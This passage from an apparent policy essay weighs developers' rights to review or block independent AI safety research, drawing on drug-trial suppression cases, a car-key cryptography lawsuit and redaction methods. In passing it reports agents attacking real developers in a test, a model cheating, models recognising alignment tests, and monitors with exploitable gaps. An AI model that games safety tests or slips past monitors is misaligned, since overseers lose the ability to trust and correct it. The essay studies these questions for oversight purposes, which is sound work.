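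The institute also had a stake in the report, which was partly about its own mistakes. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters against cyber misuse. To its credit, it published these mistakes and searched about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. But an institute that tests models should not also rule on disputes about its own reports.

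### Capture, access, expertise and speed

An independent body can come to share the interests of the company it deals with, a problem known as capture. Heiss and Freiling warn that even access to data can make researchers feel indebted, and that this may affect their work without their noticing. A standing commission on AI would deal with the same few developers for years, and its members would know that a developer could end the arrangement. Foundation funding would not remove that worry. A government institute has a more secure budget, but ministers may want developers to invest in the country. Social Science One's public complaint is some evidence that members can resist this pressure, though by then the project was in serious trouble.

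Dependence on voluntary access is harder to solve. According to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*, Meta did not repeat its partnership for the 2024 election and made its platforms harder for academics to study. The British institute is in a somewhat similar position, since Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation. An independent body can add credibility to a developer's promise to share, but only a law, such as the European Union's rules on platform data, can oblige the developer to keep it.

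Finding qualified members would be harder in AI than in social science. Many of the few people qualified to judge a paper on a model's internals work for developers, and most of the others do research of their own that they want to publish. Under King and Persily's rule, these independent researchers would have to give up publishing on the most interesting material they had seen. That restriction may be justified for research on weights, but not for every study of a chatbot's answers. Levi and Rajala (2020), in *Alternatives to Social Science One*, similarly think the model is reasonable for highly sensitive information about individuals, but perhaps not for other kinds of social data.

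The election study was extremely slow by the standards of AI, but its delay is weak evidence of how long a ruling on a few disputed passages would take. The academics had to design experiments, merge several kinds of data and get through peer review. Their first papers appeared in July 2023, more than two and a half years after the election, and *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) followed in March 2026, by which time an AI model would be long out of date. By contrast, the British institute noticed the attacks on 28 July, and newspapers were covering its report by 7 August.

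A panel could decide quickly if it already existed when a dispute began. Suppose an appeal clause in the invented team's contract gives the developer 30 days to object and the panel another 14 to decide. The team could publish the undisputed parts on day 30 and the rest, if it won, on day 44. If the developer had objected to the 15% figure, though, the paper published on day 30 would lack its main finding. The same dispute might take months if the parties first had to find panel members, negotiate confidentiality agreements and explain the model to them.

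## Whether review rights suppress or discredit unfavourable findings

An appeal panel is worth having only if developers would otherwise use their review rights to suppress unfavourable findings. Supporters of a veto expect sensible companies to do this very rarely. The AI cases can't settle the question, because there are few of them and a report that a developer had blocked would probably not be among them.

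There is much more evidence from medicine, where drug companies have for decades paid academics to test their products. Researchers have compared the research agreements with the published papers, asked investigators about pressure from funders, and followed a few disputes in detail. Economists have also tested how much people trust a paper after learning that someone with a stake in it could review the results.

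### What trial agreements allow

Before a clinical trial starts, the investigators give an ethics committee a protocol, a plan of the study that often includes the terms for publishing it. In 2006 Gøtzsche and colleagues compared 44 industry-initiated trials that Danish committees had approved in 1994–95 with 44 approved in 2004. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) report in *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* that the protocols restricted the investigators' right to publish in 40 of the older trials and 41 of the newer ones. Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016) report in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* that the sponsors could have prevented publication in half of the trials, and that none of the papers from the older group disclosed a restriction.

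Kasenda and colleagues' study covered 647 trials with industry involvement that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 protocols that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 (86%) let the company block a paper or at least review it. The researchers had planned to count those two powers separately, but the wording of the protocols was too ambiguous. This seriously limits the study's use in the dispute over AI, which is largely about the difference between blocking and reviewing. Harvard lets sponsors review papers for 30 days, so a trial on Harvard's terms would have counted among the 393.

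Paludan-Müller and colleagues counted each of the company's powers over publication separately, but in only 42 trials, which Danish committees approved in late 2012 and early 2013. The company could review papers in 30 trials and delay them in 21. Investigators were free to ignore its comments in 14 trials but had to comply with them in 13. A company whose comments are binding hardly needs a veto, because it can require a conclusion to be removed. Restrictions applied in 29 of the 32 trials where industry was the main sponsor and in 1 of the 10 where it only contributed. The researchers had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, so they could not publish detailed examples of the clauses they had counted.

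In 23 of the 42 trials, the company could also end the study early for any reason. An AI developer could similarly withdraw access once early results looked bad, and a guaranteed right to publish would be little use to a team that couldn't finish its experiment.

Some more recent protocols still bar investigators from publishing without the sponsor's consent. *Safety and efficacy of intradiscal nucleus pulposus allograft versus sham*, which covers a trial of a treatment for damaged spinal discs, requires that consent in writing but lets the sponsor publish "in its sole discretion". *Efficacy and safety of Lenzumestrocel (Neuronata-R® inj.)*, which covers a trial of a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, places much the same restriction on investigators, although the sponsor promises to release the results whatever they are.

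Universities often say they refuse such terms. Mello and colleagues surveyed 122 American medical schools in 2004, and about 85% of the 107 that took part said they would not let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether results should appear, while the other 15% would. But a contracts office may sign terms that it tells a survey it would refuse. *Suppression clauses in university health research* (2015) describes a contract that would have let an Australian government agency forbid publication, own all the intellectual property and shut the project down without notice. The university would probably have signed it, but the researchers objected. The agency explained that the clauses had been left in from an earlier template, and after long negotiation it gave way on all three. Some vetoes may remain in contracts mainly because nobody asks to have them removed.

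### Restricted trials and missing results

A company may hold a power and never use it. If companies regularly used theirs to bury results, trials with restrictive terms ought to reach journals less often than others. Kasenda and colleagues' figures allow a rough check:

| Publication terms in the protocol | Trials | Reached a journal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company may block or at least review papers | 393 | 240 | 61% |
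| No restriction | 39 | 28 | 72% |
| No terms given, or terms in a separate document | 215 | 120 | 56% |

Unrestricted trials were published more often than restricted ones, but there were only 39 of them, and the gap would have vanished if four of their 28 papers had never appeared. Trials with unknown terms were published least often. Industry-sponsored and investigator-sponsored trials reached journals at the same rate, 60%. These figures are therefore little evidence that companies use review rights to stop large numbers of papers.

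They can't show what happened to the text of the published papers. Two-thirds of the published trials had at least one author who worked for a company, and the company could influence the paper through that author.

Results also go unpublished through neglect. Lucassen, Bergmann and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers to publishing early phase clinical trials*, interviewed 21 investigators with experience of early cancer trials. When a drug fails, the company moves its staff to another project, the doctors go back to their patients, and journals take less interest. One investigator said that contracts usually include commitments to publish but that nobody upholds them. Lucassen and colleagues suggest that commercial confidentiality may be a relatively minor cause of non-publication. They chose the interviewees from the lead researchers' own contacts and did not interview the companies, so they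 can show that neglect happens but not how much non-publication it explains. Still, an AI team that was free to publish could easily leave a disappointing experiment unpublished if the developer had already replaced the model.

### Pressure that researchers report

Surveys come closer to showing how funders use their power. For *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) contacted researchers from 208 published trials on diet, exercise, smoking, drug use and sexual health, and half replied. Of the 98 who answered the questions about suppression, 18 (18%) reported at least one of seven kinds of interference. Nine said the funder had been reluctant to publish results it considered unfavourable. Six said it had asked them to alter their conclusions, and three said it had asked them to leave out findings.

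No industry-funded author reported interference. Reports were most common, at 28%, among authors funded by government bodies other than research agencies, such as health departments, which may have a policy or programme to defend. But the groups were small, so the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

The true share would be 9% if none of the authors who didn't reply had met any interference, and 59% if all of them had. McCrabb and colleagues also found their authors through published trials, so they would have missed anyone whose funder had suppressed the whole study. They think 18% is too low for this reason. However, "reluctance" can mean anything from a mild complaint to a ban, and all of these trials were published.

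An older Australian survey is more relevant to data holders. In August 2006 Yazahmeidi and Holman surveyed 302 public health academics at 17 universities, and 64 (21%) reported suppression of their own research, according to *An end to suppressing public health information*. The suppression happened where a government agency had commissioned the work or provided the data and put conditions on the release of the results, or where government employees belonged to the research team. In 48% of cases the researchers believed that the agency had acted because their work drew attention to failings in health services. The agency succeeded in 87% of instances, according to a summary by Civil Liberties Australia.

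That last figure is alarming, though researchers may remember the disputes they lost better than those they won. The 21% also covers five and a half years of work, so the risk to any single project was lower. Fewer than half of the academics approached took part. Nobody asked the officials for their account, and an official who held back a paper because its figures looked wrong would not call that suppression.

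Delaying publication can do as much damage as banning it when a decision is imminent. In a 2016 inquiry for a science charity, the former judge Stephen Sedley examined government-commissioned research that had been published late. According to McCrabb and colleagues, he observed that Parliament had made a critical decision on minimum alcohol pricing without key findings that the Department of Health had deliberately delayed.

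Researchers who work for an organisation with a stake in their findings seem to face more suppression than outsiders. In a survey of Australian ecologists and conservation scientists, 34% of those in government and 30% of those in industry reported suppression, compared with 5% of those in universities. Much of this suppression affected internal communication and the media rather than journal papers. In Canada, 24% of federal scientists said they had been asked to exclude findings from a report. This is some reason to want AI safety results from researchers the developer doesn't employ, whatever the terms of publication.

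Few of these surveys compare researchers who depend on an interested funder with similar researchers who don't. One that did, a 2006 survey of American life scientists, found that 5% of those with industry funding had had a publication delayed by more than six months to "inhibit the dissemination of undesired results". Among those without such funding the share was 1%, report Kneller, Mongeon and colleagues (2014), in *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*. In an earlier survey of more than 2,000 academic life scientists, 20% had delayed a publication for that long, and 28% of those had done so to slow the spread of undesired results. That comes to

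0.20 × 0.28 = 5.6%

of all the scientists. The survey's authors meant the category to include self-censorship as well as pressure from sponsors. Industry funding thus goes with more hiding of bad results, but most scientists with such funding report none. The comparison also can't separate the effect of a review right from the effect of the money.

The companies' best evidence comes from *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues, 2018), a survey of lead academic authors on 200 trials fully funded by companies and published in leading medical journals. Of the 80 who answered, most found the collaboration beneficial. Three said the company had delayed publication, and nine reported disagreements with it, mostly about the trial's design or reporting.

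However, these trials had all been published in prestigious journals, and 83% of the 200 lead authors had other financial ties to the funder. The company took part in reporting the results of 87% of the trials and in analysing the data of 73%, while academics took part in the analysis of only 40%. A company that analyses the data and helps to write the paper has little need to block it. So a low rate of complaints may mean that companies don't interfere with academics' work, or that academics did little independent work for them to interfere with.

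### Betty Dong's thyroid study

Synthroid was the leading brand of levothyroxine, a hormone that people with an underactive thyroid take daily. In 1987 its maker, Flint Laboratories (later Boots Pharmaceuticals), commissioned Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with cheaper versions. The contract barred her from publishing the data without the company's written consent.

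Twenty-two women took Synthroid, one rival brand and two generics in turn, each for six weeks. By the end of 1990, Dong had found that the four products were equivalent. This undermined the company's claim that Synthroid was more reliable, which it used to justify a higher price.

Boots argued that the study was badly flawed and complained to senior people at the university, but the university's own inquiries found only minor problems. In 1994 Dong and her colleagues submitted a paper to *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association. It passed peer review, and the journal scheduled it for publication on 25 January 1995. Dong withdrew it less than two weeks before that date, after Boots had threatened legal action under the consent clause and the university's lawyers had warned the researchers that they would have to defend themselves.

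Scientists at Boots then published their own analysis of Dong's data and reached the opposite conclusion. Doctors could not read the analysis by the researchers who had carried out the experiment until about two years later.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported the affair in April 1996. Under pressure from the publicity and the Food and Drug Administration, Knoll, which had taken over the product, dropped its opposition. *JAMA* published the paper on 16 April 1997, more than six years after Dong had the results. She and her co-authors estimated that switching to the cheaper products could save Americans $356 million a year.

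Some people at Boots may have believed that the study was bad. If Boots had held only a right to comment, it could have published its criticisms alongside the paper and let other specialists judge them. The consent clause instead let the company decide whether a study of its own product could be published. Boots never had to prove in court that the methods were wrong, or even that the clause was enforceable, because the threat of a lawsuit was enough. Checking the paper for confidential data would have found nothing to remove, since it was the result that damaged Boots.

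The affair became public because Dong persisted until a journal accepted her paper, and a newspaper then took an interest. A researcher who gave up in 1990 would have left no public record of the dispute. The case is therefore good evidence of what a consent clause makes possible, but not of how often companies behave as Boots did.

### Nancy Olivieri and deferiprone

Nancy Olivieri's dispute with the Canadian drug company Apotex is harder to judge, because experts disagreed about the science as well as the contract. Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was testing deferiprone, a drug that removes the excess iron that builds up in people who need regular blood transfusions. In 1996 she concluded that the drug was failing to control iron in some patients, and she wanted to warn them. Apotex disagreed with her reading of the data, ended the Toronto trials and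 threatened to sue if she disclosed her concerns. One of her contracts gave the company control over disclosure for a year after the trial ended.

She told her patients anyway. She later identified what she believed was a risk of liver damage, and published her findings in 1998.

Apotex and some specialists rejected her interpretation. Other researchers did not find the same liver damage, and regulators in Europe and later the United States approved deferiprone for some patients. A 1998 review for the hospital criticised how she had reported the risk, but a 2001 inquiry for the Canadian Association of University Teachers largely vindicated her and faulted both Apotex and the institutions that had failed to support her.

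Her case for speaking out did not depend on whether she was right about the drug. Patients taking a medicine have good reason to want to hear about a serious concern while experts still disagree about it, and a company that sells the medicine should not decide whether they hear.

Institutions responded to these scandals. Kneller and colleagues report that after the Toronto dispute, the university and all its affiliated hospitals announced a ban on clauses that let sponsors "suppress or otherwise censor research results". By 2014 most American and Canadian research universities had written policies that, like Harvard's, allowed only limited delays. A careful university would therefore probably not sign a contract like Dong's or Olivieri's now, but those contracts are still a fairly good guide to what can happen under a clause such as OpenAI's.

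### Whether readers believe a reviewed paper

A review right can also do harm without changing a word, if readers stop trusting papers that have gone through it. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) tested how conflicts of interest affect trust, using a randomised survey of economists and a representative sample of the American public. A financial, professional or ideological conflict reduced trust in an economics paper's findings by 28% on average.

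According to Chicago Booth's *Infographic Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research*, some conflicts of interest affected trust much more than others. Trust fell by about half when a paper disclosed that its data provider had the right to review the results, and rose by 12% when it disclosed that the provider had waived that right. A paper that readers would otherwise rate 60 out of 100 for trust would get about 30 in the first case and 67 in the second.

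Barrios and colleagues also estimate that a conflicted paper is worth only 61% as much as one without a conflict, a discount of 39%. This is larger than the fall in trust because readers may already suspect that some papers with no disclosure are conflicted. For example, suppose that they value a clean paper at 100 and a conflicted one at 61, and think that four in ten ordinary papers are secretly conflicted. They will value an ordinary paper at

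0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 61 = 84.4.

When people learn that the paper really does have a conflict of interest, they lower its value from 84.4 to 61, a fall of 28%. The discount therefore depends on how common they expect conflicts to be, and critics writing in ProMarket think the assumptions behind the discount need rethinking. The direct results on the right to review do not depend on the model.

Those results measure what people say about papers in a survey, and they don't show whether the distrust is deserved. Some respondents may have taken a "right to review" to mean a right to censor. If so, a developer that asked only for advance notice could lose trust over a power it didn't have, unless the paper explained the terms precisely.

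A veto should also reduce the credibility of favourable findings more than that of unfavourable ones. Suppose 100 teams each study a model, and 50 correctly find a serious problem while the other 50 correctly find none. Developers block 20 of the unfavourable papers and persuade another 10 teams to soften theirs until they seem favourable. The public then sees 60 favourable papers, 10 of them misleading, and 20 unfavourable papers, all correct. Readers who know about the veto should doubt the favourable papers but have no new reason to doubt the unfavourable ones.

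By this reasoning, METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model is more credible because OpenAI reviewed it and did not block it, but the same review makes METR's reassuring conclusions about catastrophic risk less credible. A developer whose model really is safe is therefore worse off with a veto, because it weakens the evidence the developer most wants people to believe.

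Readers can make such allowances only if they know about the veto, and in medicine they seldom do. Kasenda and colleagues found 240 published trials whose protocols let the company block or review papers. Of the resulting papers, 45 disclosed this, 177 didn't mention any agreement, and 18 gave the impression that the authors were free to publish. Readers who marked down every paper that admitted to company review would have penalised those 45 for disclosing it and trusted the other 195. Most of these papers date from before about 2010, and journals have since asked for fuller disclosure. But much AI safety research appears on the websites of developers and evaluators, where no journal editor asks about the contract, and some of OpenAI's published terms make the agreement itself confidential.

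*Enhancing Credibility of Chemical Safety Studies* compares five sets of criteria for reliable research, all of which require the lead researcher to have a written right to publish without the sponsor's prior approval. The sponsor may still read a draft, since its comments could make the report more accurate, but the parties must agree in advance on the grounds and time limits for its review. These criteria are expert opinions about what makes research credible, so they don't show that papers meeting them are more accurate. They are consistent with the survey results, in which a data provider gained trust by giving up power over the paper.

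### From drug trials to AI models

None of these studies compares projects in which the company had a veto with similar projects in which it had only a notice period. There is strong evidence that interested parties sometimes suppress unfavourable results, but the evidence that a veto makes them do so more often than a weaker right would is mostly the Dong case, along with the fact that a company can withhold consent only when its consent is required.

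The survey percentages should not be applied to AI developers. In medicine, ethics committees held the trial protocols, so researchers could count the trials that were never published in a journal. Nobody has a comparable record of AI evaluations. Only published evaluations are available to read, and Rasmussen and colleagues' sample was likewise limited to published work. The available evaluations may also omit some of what the evaluators found, as METR's Frontier Risk Report did.

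In some ways an AI developer has less control over research than a drug company. It may provide only access while someone else pays the researchers, and an evaluator such as METR does its own analysis and writes its own report. This makes it harder for the developer to interfere quietly, but it also makes a veto more valuable, because the developer can't rely on its own employees to shape the paper.

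In other ways a developer's control is greater. Anyone could have bought Synthroid and three other thyroid products at a pharmacy and repeated Dong's experiment. If a developer blocked the invented paper, nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment that produced the 15%. Only a few developers have the most capable models, so a team that quarrelled with one of them would also lose access to much of what it studies.

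Shorter delays also matter more in AI than in the life sciences. The surveys of life scientists counted only delays of more than six months, so a developer that held back every critical paper for five months would have caused none by that measure.

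## Whether secret or dangerous detail can be removed without hiding the finding

A developer doesn't need a veto to protect its secrets if a checker can remove them from a paper without hiding the result. This works fairly well in statistical enclaves, because checkers can apply a rule about small counts without considering what a table implies. Research on model weights needs different rules. A checker would have to look for the weights themselves, large files of activations, facts about the model's architecture and training, and text that would help somebody misuse the model.

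### What each kind of access can expose

In May 2026 Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), published a matrix that rates kinds of access to a model against kinds of harm. A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps noticeably, and "low" that it helps only a little or indirectly. Part of the matrix looks like this:

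| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding its abilities | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Reading the internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing the internals | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | Medium | High |

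Someone who can read a model's internals may be able to copy its weights. Training data don't let anyone copy a model, but together with the developer's methods they are nearly instructions for building a similar one.

The invented team belongs in the third row, because under the matrix, changing a model's activations counts as changing its internals, even if the weights stay the same. RUSI considers this the riskiest kind of access overall. But most of the danger comes from what an intruder or a dishonest researcher could do during the work, such as planting a hidden fault in the model, and checking the finished paper wouldn't prevent that. RUSI's suggested controls include computing environments that allow no exports, session logs and expiring passwords. Evaluators do attract attackers. According to METR's *Updates*, someone stole one of its access keys in 2026, though the key was only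 for public models and METR believes no sensitive information got out.

The last row is more awkward for researchers because its high rating for accidental exposure covers leaks of "sensitive findings", which makes the findings themselves something to protect. RUSI was writing about leaks, not planned publication, but a developer could copy the matrix into a contract as its definition of protected information, which would then cover the 15% figure. The ratings are also too rough for that purpose. They came from three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and RUSI calls them indicative.

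### Large files and short secrets

The pattern that the invented team found is a direction in the model's activations, which is just a list of numbers. Suppose each layer of the model has 8,192 activations and the computer stores each number in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. The direction then takes up

8,192 × 2 bytes = 16,384 bytes,

or 16 kilobytes. A trillion weights stored in the same way take up

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes,

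which is about 122 million times as much. An enclave could let each team take out one megabyte a day, which is plenty for a paper with tables and graphs. A thief who smuggled out the weights at that rate would need about 5,500 years. Storing each weight in 4 bits, at some cost in quality, would still leave more than 1,300.

Files of activations are also large. If the model has 80 layers, it produces about 1.3 megabytes of activations for every word fragment it reads. A thousand clerical tasks of 10,000 fragments each would produce 13 terabytes, more than six times the size of the model. A rival could use these files to train an imitation on the model's internal workings as well as its answers. The team can support its argument without publishing them, using only one score per task for how strongly the pattern was present, which comes to 2 kilobytes for all thousand tasks.

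A size limit therefore has the main advantage of a minimum count in statistics. It stops the most valuable material from leaving, anyone can apply it, and it works the same way whether or not the paper reflects well on the developer.

A size limit does not protect short secrets. A sentence that reveals an unpublished trick in the model's design might take up 100 bytes, and a prompt that gets past the safeguards a few hundred. Even the 16-kilobyte direction reveals a small secret, because anyone who receives the file can count the numbers in it and learn the model's width, which is 8,192 activations per layer.

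Some outputs reveal the width less obviously. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may be able to work it out from log-probabilities, the scores a model gives to each possible next word fragment, without seeing any activations. In a typical model, the last step multiplies the final activations, h, by a fixed table of weights, W, to get a list of raw scores:

z = W × h.

The list of scores z may have 100,000 entries, one for each text fragment in the model's vocabulary, but it is computed from only 8,192 numbers, a count called the model's width. If somebody collects 10,000 of these lists, only about 8,192 will be independent, and the rest will be combinations of those. Counting the independent lists gives the width, even though a checker could go through a spreadsheet of the scores cell by cell and find nothing secret.

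Separate facts can also combine, as the counts of 62 and 58 did in the hospital table. The simplest common kind of language model has roughly 12 × layers × width² weights. If a paper says that the pattern is in layer 50 of 80 and includes the direction, a competitor can estimate the size of the model:

12 × 80 × 8,192² ≈ 64 billion weights.

The formula fails for models that use only some of their weights on each word, as the largest ones often do, but a competitor would know which formula to try instead.

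The remedies are much like those in statistics. The team can write that the pattern is "a little past the middle of the model", which is enough for readers to follow the argument, and can publish one score per task rather than the complete lists. But the checker has to know a good deal about language models and about what the developer has already made public. A sentence about architecture has no equivalent of the threshold of 10. A reasonable substitute is to make the developer explain what a competitor could learn from the passage and how, which it could do for the width but would struggle to do for the 15%.

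### The invented paper, part by part

A checker with these rules might sort the paper as follows:

| Part of the paper | Decision | What readers would see |
|---|---|---|
| The 3% and 15%, with the number of tasks | Publish | The figures as the team wrote them |
| Tests of whether suppression damaged the model generally | Publish | The results in full |
| The conclusion about the developer's safety tests | Publish | The team's own wording |
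| How the team found and suppressed the pattern | Summarise | The general method |
| Where in the model the pattern is | Summarise | "A little past the middle" |
| The 8,192 numbers of the direction | Withhold | How well the direction separated tests from real use |
| Raw activations | Withhold | One score per task |
| Unpublished design details | Withhold | A note that the team removed them |

The instructions for suppressing the pattern seemed the hardest part to classify because they are both the team's method and a possible aid to misuse. Separating the general method from the numbers makes this easier. The method is already public, because Heidari and colleagues described how to find such directions in models that anyone can download. The numbers work only in the model they came from, and customers who send it questions can't alter its activations. Only the developer, other approved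 researchers and anyone who had stolen the weights could use the numbers, and a thief could retrain the model to remove its safeguards anyway.

Withholding the numbers also takes little away from readers. Even if the paper published the direction, they couldn't check the 15% without the model's weights. Another team with access to the same model could check it, and they could get the direction inside the enclave. The result would be hard to verify however the paper was worded, because the weights are secret.

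The case would be harder if the unpublished design details included the fact that the developer trained the model on examples resembling its own safety tests, and the team thought this was why the model behaves better when it detects a test. The paper could still report the two percentages, but not the explanation. Customers would know that the safety tests were misleading, but other developers wouldn't learn how to avoid the same mistake, which might be the most useful thing in the paper.

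### *Volkswagen v Garcia*

A company and researchers can disagree widely about what must be removed from a paper, as a dispute over car keys shows. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham, with Roel Verdult and Barış Ege of Radboud University in the Netherlands, found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a system that Volkswagen and several other manufacturers used. It was meant to stop a car from starting unless the right key was present. The researchers told the chip's maker in November 2012, about nine months before they planned to present their paper at a computer-security conference in Washington.

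Volkswagen and the defence company Thales went to the High Court in London to stop the researchers from publishing their paper. The companies argued that it would reveal a secret algorithm and help thieves. The researchers had worked out the algorithm from a key-programming tool that had been available online since 2009, and neither company had given them the algorithm in confidence. Volkswagen was willing to let them publish a version without the algorithm, but they declined. Their refusal is understandable, since a cryptographer can hardly judge an attack on an algorithm without seeing the algorithm.

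In June 2013 Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction barring publication of the algorithm until a full trial. He recognised the value of academic free speech but gave more weight to the security of millions of cars. He also thought the companies had an arguable case that whoever made the tool had obtained the algorithm improperly.

After long negotiations, the paper appeared in August 2015, two years late, with one sentence removed. According to Verdult, the sentence described one component of the calculations on the chip.

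Removing one sentence can matter a great deal, because without the component it described, a casual thief might be unable to rebuild the algorithm, while a specialist could still follow the argument. The rest of the paper may also have been more dangerous in 2013 than in 2015, though many cars stay on the road far longer than two years and their chips are difficult to replace. The outcome therefore doesn't prove that removing the sentence would have been enough at the start, but it suggests that the two sides spent two years on a problem that a competent editor with authority to decide might have solved before the conference.

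An AI developer would have a stronger legal case than Volkswagen did for removing design details that the developer had supplied under a confidentiality agreement, but not necessarily for removing the researchers' own measurements.

### When the secret is the evidence

Secret detail can easily be removed from the invented paper without hiding its main finding, which compares two numbers that aren't secret. This is harder with findings about a developer's own safeguards, because the evidence that persuades the evaluator may be exactly what an attacker would like to know.

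In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intends. An appendix describes how the company monitors internal use of the models. METR read a private version of the report. In their review that October, Jurkovic and colleagues gave as their best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

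Anthropic could have a good reason to withhold such examples. An attacker can learn what to try from a description of misbehaviour that the monitors missed, and a future model might learn the same thing if the description ended up in its training data. But without the examples, readers of the public report would have thought too highly of the monitoring, and they could not have corrected this view themselves. The reviewers' warning partly made up for this by showing readers which way the public evidence was misleading, though not by how much.

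Numbers can sometimes be published in place of the removed detail. If an evaluator plants 40 attempts at misbehaviour and the monitors miss 6, the evaluator can publish the miss rate of 15% without describing any of the 6. But a few examples found by chance don't give a rate, and a single example could be a rare event or a sign of a common problem.

Evaluators can also publish how much effort it took to find a weakness. In March 2026 METR announced that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it announced a similar exercise at OpenAI, with one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Readers don't need to know where the holes are to learn that one or two experts can find them within three weeks. But they do need some idea of how serious the holes are, which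 is harder to convey in general terms.

METR's conclusion in October rested on the models' limited abilities, so the evidence about monitoring will matter more as the models become more capable. Permanently leaving some of that evidence out of the public record would therefore be a mistake.

### A verdict with most of the evidence missing

Anthropic removed much more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report the House of Commons committee later asked to see in full. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

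Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's conclusions that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR also saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so other researchers can't look for one that METR missed. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence, but readers can't check whether it does.

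METR included a table in its report to show which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and METR says the table and other notes cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. This is better than leaving out passages without comment, but METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the secret information.

A summary can also mislead even when everything in it is true. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares how the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report described the acceleration of its research by AI. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR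 calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

A reader of the public version could tell that the number was below 2, but not whether it was closer to 1.2 or 1.97. The difference mattered because METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

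Rounding the counts in a statistical table protects patients without hiding the finding, because readers rarely care whether a count is 58 or 60. Here, the reader cared which side of a threshold the figure was on and how sure the company was. If the invented team had to replace "3% and 15%" with "somewhat more often", its paper would also lose information that readers need. A summary should therefore keep the approximate size of an effect and the uncertainty about it. The researchers should write the summary, and the developer should point out any secret that remains.

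### Findings that separate cleanly and findings that don't

How clear a finding remains after redaction depends largely on how much interpretation its evidence needs. Rates and comparisons need little. If a model breaks a rule in 150 of 1,000 tasks, readers can understand the result without seeing the activations, as long as they know what the tasks were and how the team counted. Evidence that a model can do something also needs little interpretation, since one good demonstration is enough.

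Removing secret detail usually leaves criticism of an argument intact too. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work or its users'. METR had an unredacted copy, and its main disagreement was that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests, which would make their results less reliable. Anyone can follow that objection without the redacted passages. The review also summarised what Anthropic would redact for the public. For an earlier sabotage risk report, Anthropic had shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). An outsider who has both can judge whether the public version still supports its conclusion.

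A team that has found a way around a model's safeguards can publish the success rate and the broad type of harm, and give the dangerous prompt only to the developer and another evaluator who can confirm that it works. But announcing the weakness will still encourage other people to look for it, so the result, as well as the prompt, may have to be withheld until the weakness is fixed.

Overall judgements of risk are the hardest findings to separate from secret or dangerous detail. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence about Anthropic's research had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Competent people could have reached different conclusions from the same material. When an evaluator publishes only its conclusion, readers can't judge whether the evidence supports it.

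Removing detail would matter less in an older science. A doctor who reads that a drug lowered blood pressure by ten points knows what that means, because everyone measures blood pressure in much the same way. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to game them. So the meaning of "we judge the risk to be low" depends heavily on who made the judgment and what evidence they saw.

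Careful editing can't satisfy both sides for findings of this last kind. Either more outsiders see the evidence in confidence, as the House of Commons committee requested, or the public has to trust the evaluator. Most experiments on a model's weights don't require that choice because they end in measurements, as the invented experiment did. A developer that says it can't protect its secrets without suppressing the measurements should have to show why.

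## Whether developers would still grant access, and what the law can require

A developer can avoid disputes over its secrets by refusing researchers access to its weights. University researchers in the United States and Europe have no general legal right to study a company's model from the inside, so they depend on developers to grant access. If stronger publication rights led developers to grant less access, the public could learn less than it would if developers could veto publication.

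### The bargaining argument

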